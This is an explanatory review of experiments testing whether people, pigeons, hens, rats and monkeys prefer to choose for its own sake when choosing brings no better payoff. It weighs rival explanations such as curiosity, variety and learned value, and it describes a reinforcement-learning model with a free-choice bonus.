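# Evidence that humans and animals value choice and control for their own sake

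## What it means to value choice or control for its own sake

People and many other animals like to decide things for themselves, usually because choosing gets them a better result. Someone who picks their own lunch, for example, gets a lunch they like. But psychologists have found that humans, rats, pigeons and monkeys also prefer to choose in tests where choosing brings no better result. Some psychologists conclude that people and animals want choice, or the control that tends to come with it, for its own sake. Whether that conclusion holds depends on how well the tests rule out more ordinary reasons for choosing.

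In a simple demonstration of the effect, Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022), in *Choosing to choose or not*, had 107 students in Haifa open one of two closed boxes on a screen fifty times and collect the 1, 3 or 5 points that appeared. In another block of fifty trials, the computer put a green frame round one box, and only that box would open. The points came in the same order in both blocks, so neither way of playing earned more. The experimenters then let each student say how to play a third block, and 81% wanted to pick the boxes themselves. The students did not seem to think they had earned more by choosing: their average guess was about 106 points when choosing and 102 when following the computer, a difference well within chance. But they had enjoyed choosing more (6.5 against 5.0 on a nine-point scale), and those with the largest gap in enjoyment were the most likely to want to choose again.

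### Final and instrumental desire

Those students may have wanted to choose, or they may have wanted something that choosing usually brings. A *final desire* is wanting something for itself, and not only for what it brings. An *instrumental desire* is wanting something because one expects it to bring something else one wants.

If a woman drives to work only because the train is ten minutes slower, her desire to drive is instrumental, and she would stop if the train became as fast. If she keeps driving after the train speeds up, she may still be doing it because the car is cheaper, more private, or has a better radio. Each time one of these advantages is removed and she still drives, it becomes more plausible that she simply likes driving, though no single removal proves it. Experiments on choice work the same way, and they fail when an advantage that nobody thought of remains.

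A person can want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), which calls final desires "intrinsic", gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. So people may have a final desire for choice even though choice is often useful. Its usefulness just makes the desire hard to detect, because when choice is useful, people would behave the same with or without a final desire for it.

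The Encyclopedia also describes "realizer" desires. Someone who wants to be civil may want to hold back from yelling at a drunk in the street, and holding back is not a means to civility, it is a piece of civility. A student might want to pick a box in just this way, because picking is a small piece of being in control. Control would then be what the student finally wants, with choice as an instance of it. (A philosopher who thinks that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for itself would say that the students were after the enjoyment, so the verdict depends partly on one's theory of desire.)

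### Choice without control, control with little choice

From here on, *choice* means having two or more actions available and selecting among them oneself. *Control* means that one's actions affect what happens. The two usually occur together, which is why people treat them as the same thing.

In a fair lottery, people can have a choice without having control over whether they win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, ran online lotteries in which some people picked a number from 1 to 6 and others received one at random, after which the computer drew the winning number. Everyone had a one in six chance of winning. The people who picked controlled which number they held but not whether it won, so a claim about control should specify what is being controlled.

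A person in a corridor with one working light switch has little choice but a lot of control. They can only press the switch or leave it alone, but that determines whether the corridor is light or dark. Control still requires some choice, because a person who could do nothing except press the switch would get the light no matter what they wanted, and it would be odd to say that they controlled it.

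The box game is hard to place in either of these cases. In both kinds of block, a student's click opened a box, so students had equal control over that. Letting them pick the box gave them a choice but no control over the points, because the sequence was fixed. The students could not know this, because the other box stayed shut and, as far as they knew, could have held a different number.

This leads to a further distinction between the control a subject has and the control it believes it has. Ly, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, trace the belief to three sources: the opportunity to choose, a real dependence of outcomes on actions, and the rate at which good outcomes occur. The third source complicates experiments, because frequent good outcomes can make people feel in control even when their actions have no effect. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive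 and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience Those Events* gives the example of two keys, each of which produces a happy face 75% of the time. People trying to produce happy faces will report some control over them. If the rate is lowered to 25%, they report little or none, though the choice of key makes no difference at either rate.

### Reward, reinforcement and expected value

Most of the terms used to describe the experiments come from the study of animal learning. A *reward* is an outcome that an individual wants and will act to get, such as food. *Reinforcement* is the process by which an action becomes more frequent because of what followed it. For example, a rat that gets food after pressing a lever will press it more often.

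Food is rewarding without any training. A *conditioned reinforcer* is something that has become rewarding by being paired with a reward such as food. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes the standard demonstration. A light comes on before each delivery of food to a rat, and later the rat will press a lever repeatedly just to see the light, even when no food is present.

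The rat may want the light only because it still hopes for food, which would make the desire instrumental. To test this, Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that the light meant sugar water, then paired sugar water with a chemical that made them sick. The rats kept pressing for the light, and Rigoli concludes that it had become an end in its own right. The wider evidence is less clear. In related work by Rescorla, rats stopped reacting to a cue for food once the food had lost its value. Rigoli thinks such a cue works partly as a means and partly as an end.

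Over a lifetime, choosing has mostly gone together with getting what one prefers, so choice could have become a conditioned reinforcer, as the light did. People often offer this as a debunking explanation, and it may be one, but it covers two possibilities. The chooser may still expect choosing to bring better outcomes, which makes the desire instrumental, or may have come to want choice regardless of the outcome, which makes it a final desire that was learned. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody is born wanting a particular hockey team to win, but fans still want it for its own sake.

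The *expected value* of an option is its average payoff over many tries, which equals the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays one euro three times in four has an expected value of 0.75 euros.

This calculation matters because two options may offer equal rewards only if the subject chooses well. In a *two-stage choice test*, the subject first picks between a *free option*, which leads to a further choice, and a *forced option*, which leads to one assigned action. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes and the controllability of the environment* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test with abstract pictures as the final targets. In one condition, the free option led to two pictures, one rewarded on 75% of trials and the other on 25%, while the forced option led to a single picture rewarded on 75%.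 The options are equal only for someone who always picks the better picture, since picking at random after the free option is rewarded on 50% of trials. If the computer had instead assigned one of the two unequal pictures at random on the forced option, that option would also have been rewarded 50% of the time, and a subject could have chosen the free option simply to get more reward.

### Effectance and its successors

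The idea that control might be a basic motive comes mostly from the Harvard psychologist Robert White. In the mid-twentieth century, the leading experimental account of motivation was Clark Hull's drive theory, which held that a bodily need such as hunger pushes an animal to act, and that the animal learns whatever relieves the need. Exploration, play and idle handling of objects fitted this theory badly because they relieve no obvious need. In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) proposed a further motive, *effectance*, which is the urge to have effects on one's surroundings and operates when no drive is pressing. He described its reward as "a feeling of efficacy", a phrase from a later monograph that *Mastering uncertainty* quotes in discussing why people enjoy video games.

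Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, name White as the most direct predecessor of their self-determination theory, which holds that people have three innate psychological needs: competence (roughly White's effectance), relatedness to others, and autonomy. In the terms used here, effectance is about control. Autonomy is closer to choice but is not the same, since Deci and Ryan use the word to mean the experience of acting in accord with oneself. They object when others equate it with independence or with the belief that one controls events.

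For Deci and Ryan, a need is something without which people do badly, as plants do without water. People can need a thing without aiming at it, so the theory does not quite say that they have a final desire for control. Children, for example, benefit from feeling competent at play, but they do not play in order to feel competent. Deci and Ryan even suspect that an unusually strong desire to be in control develops when people's needs have been frustrated. So even good evidence that people flourish when they have control is not yet evidence that they want it for its own sake.

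### What else could explain the preference

When a subject takes the free option, at least six explanations compete with a final desire for choice or control.

| Rival explanation | Why the subject would take the free option | Result that would count for it |
|---|---|---|
| Better payoff | It earns more, or the subject thinks so | The preference vanishes once the best payoffs are equal and the subject knows it |
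| Curiosity | There is something to find out | The preference fades as the subject learns what each action pays |
| Variety | It is less monotonous | The subject keeps switching between the actions, and loses the preference when the forced option varies as much |
| Keeping options open | A spare action is insurance against change | The preference grows when payoffs may still change, and goes when they are fixed and known |
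| Illusion of control | The subject believes that its own picks win more often | Choosers rate their chances above those of non-choosers at identical odds, and the preference follows the ratings |
| Learned value | Choosing has gone with good outcomes in the past | The preference is as strong before any choosing in the test as after it, and weakens after long training in which choosing pays worse |

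A single well-designed condition can test several rows at once. In the most extreme version of the test by Munuera and colleagues, one picture on the free option always paid and the other never did, while the forced picture always paid. People learned this within about a dozen trials. After that they had nothing left to learn, and nearly everyone stuck to the good picture. The free option paid slightly less than the forced one (98.9% against 100%) because people occasionally slipped, yet they still took it 66% of the time. They might have liked having a second picture there even if they never picked it, so in another experiment the computer picked at random between two pictures on the forced option, which gave that option at least as much variety. People still took the free option 69% of the time.

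According to the review *To know or not to know?*, pigeons and starlings will choose an option that tells them early whether food is coming, even when they can't use the information and the option is five times less profitable. A preference this strong could be mistaken for a preference for choice in any test where the free option carries more information than the forced one. Whether the birds want the information is disputed. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* describes an alternative, in which the signal for food becomes a conditioned reinforcer while the signal for no food has little effect, so the bird seeks only the signal for food.

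A learner can also come to overestimate the rewards of the free option because of how it learns. Suppose the free option offers two pictures that each give a reward half the time, but after a few tries one seems to give it 60% of the time and the other 40%. A learner that values the free option by its best picture will estimate 60%, while its estimate for the single forced picture will be 50% on average. It will then prefer the free option without valuing choice itself, because it used the larger of two noisy estimates. This bias should disappear when the pictures differ clearly and their rewards are certain, which is another reason to run the extreme condition.

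The illusion of control looks weaker than its reputation. Across 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, Klusowski and colleagues found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome. In the first lottery, choosers rated their chances at 5.49 on a nine-point scale and non-choosers at 5.45. The effect did not appear when the odds were vague either. They also explain how choosers can seem more confident even when choosing hasn't changed their beliefs. If some people already think the middle ticket is lucky, they will pick it when they can and rate it highly, whereas people given a random ticket will mostly hold a different one. These experiments measured confidence rather than the preference for choosing, so they make the illusion an unlikely explanation of that preference but don't test it directly.

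Learned value is the hardest of the six to exclude, because no experimenter can undo a lifetime of choosing. Shoval and colleagues tested it indirectly. They argue that a preference built up over decades should not change much when people merely imagine the game or do an unrelated mental task while playing. The preference dropped in both cases, which they take as a sign that the process of choosing is itself rewarding. This is suggestive, but a distracting task also makes choosing more effortful, and someone with a purely learned fondness for choice might give up the choice for that reason alone.

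The rival explanations largely determine the order of the tests. A tester first offers the subject the chance to choose and sees whether the subject takes it, then equalises the payoffs so that choosing earns nothing extra. The next test measures how much reward the subject will give up to keep choosing, since a preference that disappears at the smallest loss may be little more than a tie-break. Brain recordings can then show whether the prospect of choosing triggers the same responses as food and money. After that, the tester has to separate control from choosing, by comparing outcomes that depend on the subject's actions with outcomes that don't, and by studying animals that work for food when the same food is freely available. Interpretation comes last, because only a preference that survives all these tests is worth comparing with a final desire, or with empowerment, a mathematical measure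 of how much influence an agent could have over what happens next.

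## Testing whether animals prefer to have a choice

In 1970, Voss and Homzie tested whether rats prefer to have a choice by letting them pick between two paths through a maze. One path led to a further choice of routes and the other was direct, but both led to the same outcome. Perdue, Evans and colleagues (2014) report in *Do monkeys choose to choose?* that the rats took the path with the choice of routes. Munuera and colleagues credit Voss and Homzie with popularising this two-stage choice test, but regard their conclusion that choice has value in itself as open to debate.

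Before an animal can choose meaningfully between two routes, the experimenter has to send it down each one separately, often enough for it to learn where each leads. After many trials, the experimenter swaps the routes, because a rat that habitually turns left would otherwise seem to prefer whatever is on the left.

Mazes are a crude way to test whether animals prefer to have a choice. A branching path gives a rat more to explore than a straight one, so the rat may prefer it for that reason alone. Each run also provides only one observation, so a mild preference takes many runs to detect.

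### Pigeons and the concurrent-chain procedure

In *Freedom and knowledge*, Catania (1975) replaced the paths with six keys, which are small lit discs that a pigeon pecks. Pecking the lower left or lower right key sometimes lit upper keys on the same side, and only pecks on the upper keys brought food. The free option lit two upper keys, and the bird could earn its food on either, while the forced option lit only one. Psychologists call this a *concurrent-chain procedure* because two chains of events (peck below, peck above, eat) are available at the same time.

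The timing made the two chains equally profitable. According to Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, each lower key became ready after an unpredictable wait averaging 30 seconds, and each upper key paid for the first peck after 20 seconds had gone by. A pigeon can't tell which lower key is ready, so it does best to keep pecking both, and the way it divides its pecks shows how strong its preference is:

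preference for the left = pecks on the lower left key ÷ pecks on both lower keys

Pecks on the upper keys would be a poor measure of preference. Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005) explain in *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen* that how fast a bird pecks for food depends on which pecking speeds are rewarded, so fast pecking does not necessarily mean that the bird likes the key.

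They also show how to allow for a bird that favours one side. Suppose a pigeon makes 64% of its lower pecks on the left when the free option is there, and 28% on the left when the free option is on the right. Its general leaning to the left is about halfway between, at 46%, and the gap of 0.36 comes from the free option. Real effects are much smaller, typically 0.1 or less on this scale and around 0.05 in their own birds. A gap of 0.05 is roughly what one would expect if the options differed only in that one side gave 52.5 meals an hour and the other 47.5.

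The free option changed sides seven times for each of Catania's three pigeons, and their pecking shifted with it in 20 of the 21 cases. Goldsmith repeated the experiment with six hens and found the same shift in 38 of 42 cases. Once both upper keys were lit, the hens rarely moved between them and mostly settled on one, often because of its colour or position. So they preferred to have two keys available even though they made little use of the second.

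Goldsmith also worried about the timers on the two lower keys. They ran independently, so a hen that favoured one side could collect more meals there, which might strengthen its preference. In a second experiment, whenever one lower key became ready, the other key's timer stopped until the hen had collected the meal. This kept the meals on the two sides even, and the preference for the free option was weaker. It was still weaker in a third experiment, which used shorter waits meant to increase it. Uneven meals are unlikely to have made hens follow the free option from side to side, but they could have exaggerated a slight preference.

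### Removing the other differences between the routes

Besides offering a choice, two lit keys differ from one in other ways, such as giving the animal more to look at and more variety. *How to spend a token?* (2010) shows how attractive variety can be. Capuchin monkeys could trade one token for an item from a spread of ten different foods, and another for their favourite food. In some tests, they got the favourite food by picking one of ten identical pieces. They preferred the variety token, and often used it to get a food they liked less.

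Catania made one of the two keys useless to test whether pigeons just liked two lit keys better than one. But the birds could then use the colours to tell which key gave a reward, and pigeons turned out to like informative colours too, so the experiment could not separate a preference for two keys from a preference for information.

Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, got round this by lighting four upper keys on both routes. Green keys paid and red keys never did. The free option had three green keys and one red, and the forced option had one green and three red. Each route therefore showed four keys in two colours. The colours also carried the same amount of information, measured in bits (one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss). If three keys in four pay, the uncertainty about any one key is

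−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits

and it is the same if one key in four pays, since the two terms just change places. The pigeons still consistently preferred the free option.

But having three green keys that produce food, instead of one, also makes errors less likely. A pigeon pecking at random would hit a green key 75% of the time on the free option and 25% of the time on the forced option. A miss made little difference, because the next peck on a green key after the waiting time still produced food. The preference was also small, however, so even a slight disadvantage could matter. If misses caused the preference, it should have been largest where the birds were worst at telling green from red, and Catania and Sagvolden found no systematic relation between preference and accuracy.

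Catania, de Souza and Ono dealt with errors more directly. They first taught five pigeons, one key at a time, that a green key gave food after 20 seconds, a yellow key after 40 seconds and a red key never. Then they offered green and yellow together as the free option, and green and red together as the forced option. Under both options, the pigeons typically pecked the other key at well under 1% of the rate for green, and every meal came from green, so errors were no more likely to earn food under one option than the other. All five shifted towards the free option when it first appeared, though the shift was small in two birds and temporary in a third. Catania, de Souza and Ono compare the pigeons to a diner who nearly always orders seafood but still slightly prefers a restaurant that also serves meat.

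The yellow key might have been attractive for another reason. It had been paired with food during training and the red key had not, so yellow could have become a conditioned reinforcer, something the birds liked to see whether or not they could use it. Catania, de Souza and Ono tested whether red had instead become unpleasant by offering green alone against green with red, and found no sign that it had. To argue that yellow was not attractive in itself, they cite earlier findings that pigeons don't reliably prefer the free option more when it has more keys that produce food, as they should if each key adds some appeal of its own. This argument is reasonable but indirect. A better test would put beside the green key a light that the bird had seen with food just as often but could not peck.

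Monkeys may differ from pigeons in this respect. In a 1999 experiment by Suzuki, which Perdue and colleagues describe, long-tailed macaques chose the free option more often when more of its alternatives were likely to give a reward. With more such alternatives, even a monkey that picked carelessly would have received more rewards. Errors are therefore harder to rule out as an explanation for the monkeys' behavior than for the pigeons'.

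Two keys also give a bird a larger area to peck. Cerutti and Catania (1997), in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, varied the number and size of the keys separately. Pigeons typically preferred a medium key to a small one but showed no preference between medium and large keys. They usually chose one medium key over two small ones, but they reliably preferred two medium keys to one large one. Area can't explain that last result, because the pigeons didn't prefer a large key to a medium one.

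None of these controls rules out the influence of what a pigeon has learned outside the experiment. Catania and Sagvolden suggest that birds may learn that what they currently want is more often available when they have several options. They also suggest that evolution may have favoured animals that like having alternatives.

### When animals avoid the choice

Pigeons sometimes prefer not to choose. In an experiment by Hayes, Kapust and colleagues (1981), reported in *Escape from Freedom*, the free option had a red key that gave a little food at once and a green key that gave four seconds of food after a delay. The forced option had only the green key. Goldsmith describes how the red key's meal shrank from 2 seconds to 1, then to 0.5 and 0.25. While the red key's meal was long, the pigeons preferred the free option and always pecked red. This is weak evidence about whether they valued choice,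 since only the free option had the red key.

At a quarter of a second, the pigeons began to peck the green key on both routes. The free route now gave them everything the forced route did, plus an alternative they could ignore, yet they strongly preferred the forced route. Hayes and colleagues ruled out three simple explanations, which were that the birds got less food on the free route, disliked the red key even by itself, or disliked routes with several keys. The researchers conclude that the preference depends on the kind of choice offered.

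The yellow key in the later pigeon experiment was also a worse alternative that the birds ignored, but it made the free option more attractive. The obvious difference is that red gave food immediately, which is tempting, whereas yellow was slow. A pigeon could want choice for its own sake and still avoid this choice, just as a dieter who enjoys choosing dinner may prefer a menu without cake. The result is therefore compatible with a final desire for choice, but it means that a tester can make the preference appear or disappear by changing an option that the animal hardly uses.

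Recent experience can have a similar effect. In *Effects of Experience on Preference Between Forced and Free Choice*, Ono (2004) gave some pigeons a period in which both routes had one key, and others a period in which both had two. When the birds could then choose between a forced route with one key and a free route with two, they quickly moved towards the kind they had not had recently, so pigeons used to two keys chose the route with one. The same shift appeared more slowly when only half of the trials ended in food. Ono concludes that recent experience mattered more than whether the route offered a choice.

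This casts doubt on the first shift in an experiment like Goldsmith's, where the hens had seen only single keys until the free option was introduced. The later shifts are more trustworthy because by then the hens were using both kinds of route every day.

### Monkeys that chose the order of their tasks

Perdue and colleagues tested six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys, which used a joystick to do tasks on a screen. Each block of work had four tasks: catching a moving circle, learning which of two pictures earned a reward, matching a picture to a sample, and doing the same matching after a delay. A monkey did four trials of each task and could earn one banana-flavoured pellet per trial. It could choose only the order of the tasks. It had to finish all four whatever it chose, and they were easy enough that it nearly always earned the pellets.

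At the start of each block, the monkey saw two icons. One, the free option, opened a menu of the four tasks. The other, the forced option, showed one task at a time in an order set by the computer. The monkey still had to move the cursor to each task to begin it, so both options required the same kind of movement.

In some experiments, the computer shuffled the order of the tasks at random. In others, it repeated the order that the monkey had most recently chosen. The second method is a *yoked condition*, in which one subject or trial receives the outcomes that another produced.

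Yoking the alternative to the monkey's own last order makes the test much stricter. Each monkey had a fairly stable favourite order. When the alternative was random, only the free option reliably gave the monkey its favourite, so it could have an instrumental reason to choose even though the number of pellets was the same. For example, it might prefer to do the quick tasks first because they bring pellets sooner. When the alternative was yoked, the monkey got its favourite order either way, so the free option added only the chance to choose.

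The experimenters began with the yoked comparison. The monkeys worked with ten pairs of icons for 50 blocks each, including 20 practice blocks with a single icon. The capuchins took the free option 53.5% of the time and the rhesus monkeys 51.9%, and no individual monkey had a statistically significant preference. Five of the monkeys then worked with one pair of icons for about 500 blocks and still showed no preference.

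Perdue and colleagues reply that the monkeys may have seen no difference between the icons. Since both led to the same tasks in the same order, a monkey might have treated each of them as a "start" button. So the experimenters switched to the random order, which was easier to notice. With 50 blocks per pair there was still no clear preference. After about 500 blocks with one pair, six of the eleven monkeys significantly preferred the free option and took it about two-thirds of the time. (The true count is probably seven. A capuchin called Gabe took it 250 times out of 390, which is far beyond chance, although the published p-value is .168.)

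They then tried two more pairs of icons against the random order, and then three pairs against the yoked order. The table shows the monkeys' average for each pair, starting with the 500 blocks just described. "Clearly" means outside the range of 45.5% to 54.5%. If you tossed a fair coin 480 times, the percentage of heads would fall within that range about 95% of the time.

| Order set by the computer | Pair of icons | Free option taken | Monkeys clearly above half | Monkeys clearly below half |
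|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | First | 59% | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Random | Second | 63% | 8 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Random | Third | 80% | 11 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Monkey's own last order | First | 47% | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Monkey's own last order | Second | 53% | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Monkey's own last order | Third | 53% | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Perdue and colleagues conclude that some monkeys prefer the act of choosing and that no monkey preferred the yoked icon, but their statistical test could only detect preferences for the free option. With the first yoked pair, two capuchins, Logan and Nala, took the free option on only 23% and 37% of blocks. They were more likely to have come to like one icon for some unrelated reason than to dislike choosing, since Nala was above half with the next pair and below it again with the third. If liking an icon can lower one monkey's rate to 23%, it can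 also raise another's to 60%, so the monkeys above half are weak evidence as well. Over all three yoked pairs, the average was 51%.

The best evidence for a preference comes from the rhesus monkeys with the third yoked pair. Four of the five chose the free option more than half the time, and the average across all five was 58%. The capuchins averaged 48% with the same kind of pair. The free option still had two other advantages. It showed four task icons rather than one, and it let a monkey change the order if its tastes had shifted since the last block. Even a modest preference in the yoked comparison therefore might not be a preference for choosing.

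The "start" button explanation is less convincing for these later experiments, because 500 blocks had just been enough for all eleven monkeys to learn a new pair of icons. It could still be partly right, because choosing was almost the only difference between the two options, and a monkey that doesn't notice the difference will behave like one that doesn't care about it. The monkeys also had plenty of freedom already, since they weren't hungry and could work whenever they liked, so the order of four easy tasks may have been too minor for them to care about.

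The review *Choice, control, and animal welfare* cites the experiment as showing that monkeys kept their preference when the computer repeated their own order, but only some monkeys did, and only with some of the icons. The review also describes an experiment by Perdue and Brown in which capuchins chose between two icons that differed in risk but had the same overall rate of reward. An icon that a monkey ignored shrank and eventually disappeared, and the capuchins occasionally picked the one they liked less in order to keep it. They evidently cared about having both, but a second icon is also useful in case the better one stops giving rewards.

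### What a sound animal test needs

None of these experiments has all the necessary controls. Catania and Sagvolden matched the number and variety of keys but not the number that produced food, and Perdue and colleagues matched the order of the tasks but not what was on the screen. A better test would show the same number of icons on both routes and match the forced outcomes to the animal's own recent choices. It would also provide equal meals on both routes, give the animal equal recent practice with each, and swap the sides and icons repeatedly. The statistical test should be able to detect a preference in either direction.

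The tester also needs separate evidence that the animal can tell the routes apart, or a null result will mean very little. The tester could add a short pause after the first pick and check whether the animal prepares differently for a choice than for a single assigned action. This avoids having to make one route more rewarding, which could teach the animal a new reason to prefer it.

The samples are small: three pigeons for Catania; five for Catania, de Souza and Ono; six hens for Goldsmith; and eleven monkeys for Perdue and colleagues. Each animal made many responses, so the experiments can show that a particular bird keeps choosing the free option when it switches sides, but they are much worse at showing how common this is. Five of Goldsmith's six hens behaved like Catania's pigeons, but with so few hens, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly all.

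Excluding an animal also matters more when the sample is small. Catania, de Souza and Ono left two pilot pigeons out of their graph, one because of equipment problems and the other because it strongly preferred the left key. They argue that biologists likewise discard preparations that don't work. Both birds eventually gave results similar to the others', so the exclusions did no obvious harm. But testers should set the rule for excluding animals in advance, because a bird that doesn't care about choice can look much like one that hasn't learned the task.

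## Testing whether people prefer to choose when the payoff is the same

People are easier to test than pigeons because researchers can explain the payoffs to them and ask afterwards what they believed. But researchers can also save money by asking about imaginary rewards, and then people don't risk losing any real reward by saying they prefer to choose.

Suzuki ran an early human version of the two-stage choice test in 1997. According to Munuera and colleagues, people preferred the free option when the expected rewards were equal. This result doesn't rule out most of the rival explanations. Even if all the final actions have the same expected reward, someone who is merely curious about them will take the free option, and so will someone who overrates one after a lucky run.

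Bown, Read and Summers (2002), in *The lure of choice*, offered people a choice between a single item and a pair from which they would pick later. The scenarios involved nightclubs, savings accounts and casino spinners. Because some people prefer a particular club, the researchers varied which club stood alone and which belonged to a pair. People picked the same club more often when it came in a pair, even if the other club in the pair was worse.

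They also used a four-door version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a game show. A player picks one of four doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host then opens a different door with no prize behind it. The player's door still has a 25% chance of hiding the prize, so the other two closed doors have a 37.5% chance each. More players switched when they could first decide to switch and then pick between the two doors than when they had to name a new door straight away, even though the odds were the same. But some players may have compared their one door with the other two combined, forgetting that they could open only one of those two.

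The effect seems fairly reliable, at least in experiments by the people who discovered it. In her doctoral thesis, also called *The lure of choice*, Bown (2006) reports ten experiments with 2,426 people and calls the effect moderate but robust. She also tested whether the worse item simply made the item paired with it look better, and found that this couldn't explain the results. However, Savage (2024), in *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon*, noted that nobody had directly repeated the original experiments, and approved a plan by Chan and Feldman to do so with about 1,000 people.

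None of this shows that people want choice for its own sake. A second nightclub is useful if the first turns out to be full, and picking a pair lets people put off a decision until they know more. Bown and colleagues think people follow a rule of thumb that options leading to more options are usually better. A stronger test needs people to learn each action's exact payoff and then keep choosing.

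### Two experiments with known payoffs

In their first experiment, Munuera and colleagues had 58 adults select abstract pictures to earn rewards, shown as large green euro signs. Each block of trials used new pictures and began with practice, usually 48 trials on the free option and 48 on the forced option, so that people knew both equally well. They could pick between the two options only after this practice. The researchers told them that the payoffs would stay the same after practice, which removed the main reason to keep a second picture available in case the payoffs changed.

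The forced option also showed two pictures, but a grey mark indicated which one to select, and the key for the other did nothing. So unlike the monkeys in the test with four tasks, people saw the same number of pictures whether or not they could choose.

Across blocks, the researchers raised the chance of reward for both the forced picture and the better free picture from 50% to 75% to 100%. They lowered the chance for the other free picture from 50% to 25% to zero. In a second experiment, with 36 new people, they kept the chances for the free pictures at 75% and 25% while raising the chance for the forced picture.

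| Experiment | Free pictures pay | Forced picture pays | Free option taken | Rewards given up per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% and 50% | 50% | 65% | 0 |
| 1 | 75% and 25% | 75% | 62% | 0 |
| 1 | 100% and 0% | 100% | 66% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% and 25% | 75% | 68% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% and 25% | 85% | 49% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 75% and 25% | 95% | 39% | 7.8 |

The last column assumes that people always select the better free picture. For example, someone who always took the forced option in the bottom row would get 95 rewards in 100 trials. Someone who took the free option 39 times would get

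61 × 0.95 + 39 × 0.75 = 87.2 rewards

which is about 8 fewer. Occasional slips to the worse picture would make the loss slightly larger.

When payoffs were equal, two separate groups took the free option on 62% and 68% of trials, so the basic preference replicated. As the forced option improved, the preference weakened and then reversed. Munuera and colleagues estimate that people were indifferent when the forced picture paid 88% of the time, which is 17% more often than the better free picture. This estimate comes from a fitted curve and is probably slightly too high, since people took the free option on an average of only 49% of trials when the forced picture paid 85% of the time.

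Some of the 39% in the bottom row may come from lapses rather than a willingness to give up 8 rewards for the pleasure of choosing. People who don't care about choice will still take the free option now and then, because they press the wrong key or want to check whether it has improved. Such lapses push the rate towards 50%, so they can't explain why people took the free option well over half the time when the payoffs were equal.

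Another weakness is that the block with equal payoffs always came first in the second experiment, so if people were gradually tiring of making choices, they would have shown some decline anyway. Tiring can't fully explain the results, because the other two blocks came in random order and still differed by ten points.

The rewards were also only loosely connected to money. Participants were told that 10 of their 40 euros depended on doing all the trials correctly, but everyone received the full amount, and collecting more euro signs on the screen didn't earn them more. Munuera and colleagues expect that most people would lose the preference if they were paid enough for each reward. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the preference exists than of how much people would pay for it.

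### How the rival explanations fare

People preferred the free-choice option from the first trials after practice. When the best pictures paid out 75% or 100% of the time, this preference stayed level throughout the block. When every picture paid out 50% of the time, it started lower and then rose. If curiosity about the payoffs explained the preference, it should have weakened as the pictures became familiar.

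A taste for variety does no better, since people kept preferring the free option even when the computer varied the forced picture at random.

People may also come to like things more because they chose them. Psychologists have found that this tends to happen after close decisions, perhaps because it settles people's doubts. If this *revaluation* explained the preference for the free option, the preference should be strongest when both pictures pay 50% of the time. It should vanish when one always pays and the other never does, because nobody needs to reassure themselves about picking a certain reward over nothing. But people chose the free option 65% of the time in the first condition and 66% in the second.

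The upward bias from counting only the better of two options leads to a similar prediction. If someone tries two pictures 24 times each, and both really pay 50% of the time, the one that happened to pay more often will on average have paid about 56% of the time. That would make the free option look about 6 points better than the forced one. When the pictures pay 75% and 25% of the time, the bias practically disappears, but the preference did not shrink to match.

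In the second experiment, people also estimated how often each picture paid, on a scale from 0 to 100. They put the better free picture at 70 to 73, slightly below the true figure of 75. But they tended to underestimate high probabilities, so the advantage of a forced picture that paid 95% of the time probably seemed smaller than it was, and people would have felt they were giving up less by rejecting it than the table shows.

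These results count against each explanation as a general account of the preference, but they don't show that people had the same motive in every condition. For instance, lucky runs could still explain some of the preference with equal pictures, while something else explains the preference when the payoffs were certain.

### The free-choice bonus and the people who feared the worst

The averages in the first experiment hide large differences between people. Of the 58, 41 took the free option more than half the time overall, and 17 did not. Munuera and colleagues tried to explain these differences with a model of how people learn from rewards. The model keeps a running value for each action and corrects it after each outcome:

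new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If a picture has a value of 0.6 and then gives a reward of 1, the error is 0.4, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the value to 0.64. Taking the free option brings no reward by itself, so the model updates that option's value using the values of the pictures that follow.

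The researchers then gave the model a *free-choice bonus*, a fixed amount added to the outcome of any picture selected freely. With a bonus of 0.13, a free picture that pays 75% of the time settles at a value of 0.88 instead of 0.75. A person with this bonus who valued the free choice by its better picture alone would be indifferent between choosing freely and taking a forced picture that paid 88% of the time. The group as a whole was indifferent at the same point.

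The bonus alone can't explain why some people avoided choosing. For them, the model needed to give some weight to the worse picture:

value of free option = β × value of better picture + (1 − β) × value of worse picture

Someone with β = 1 considers only the better picture, and someone with a lower β worries about the other one too. Take a person with a bonus of 0.13 and β = 0.8. When all the pictures pay 50%, both free pictures are worth 0.63, so the free option beats the forced one at 0.50. When one free picture always pays and the other never does, they are worth 1.13 and 0.13. The free option is then worth

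0.8 × 1.13 + 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.93

and the person should prefer the forced option, which is worth 1.

This pattern best described 16 of the 58 people (about 28%). They mostly liked choosing when both pictures were equally good, and liked it less as the gap between the pictures widened, even though they rarely or never selected the bad one. Among everyone else, the preference for choosing grew as the best payoff rose. The two trends cancelled out, so the average barely changed. Looking only at the average would lead a tester to conclude, wrongly, that the payoffs made no difference to anyone.

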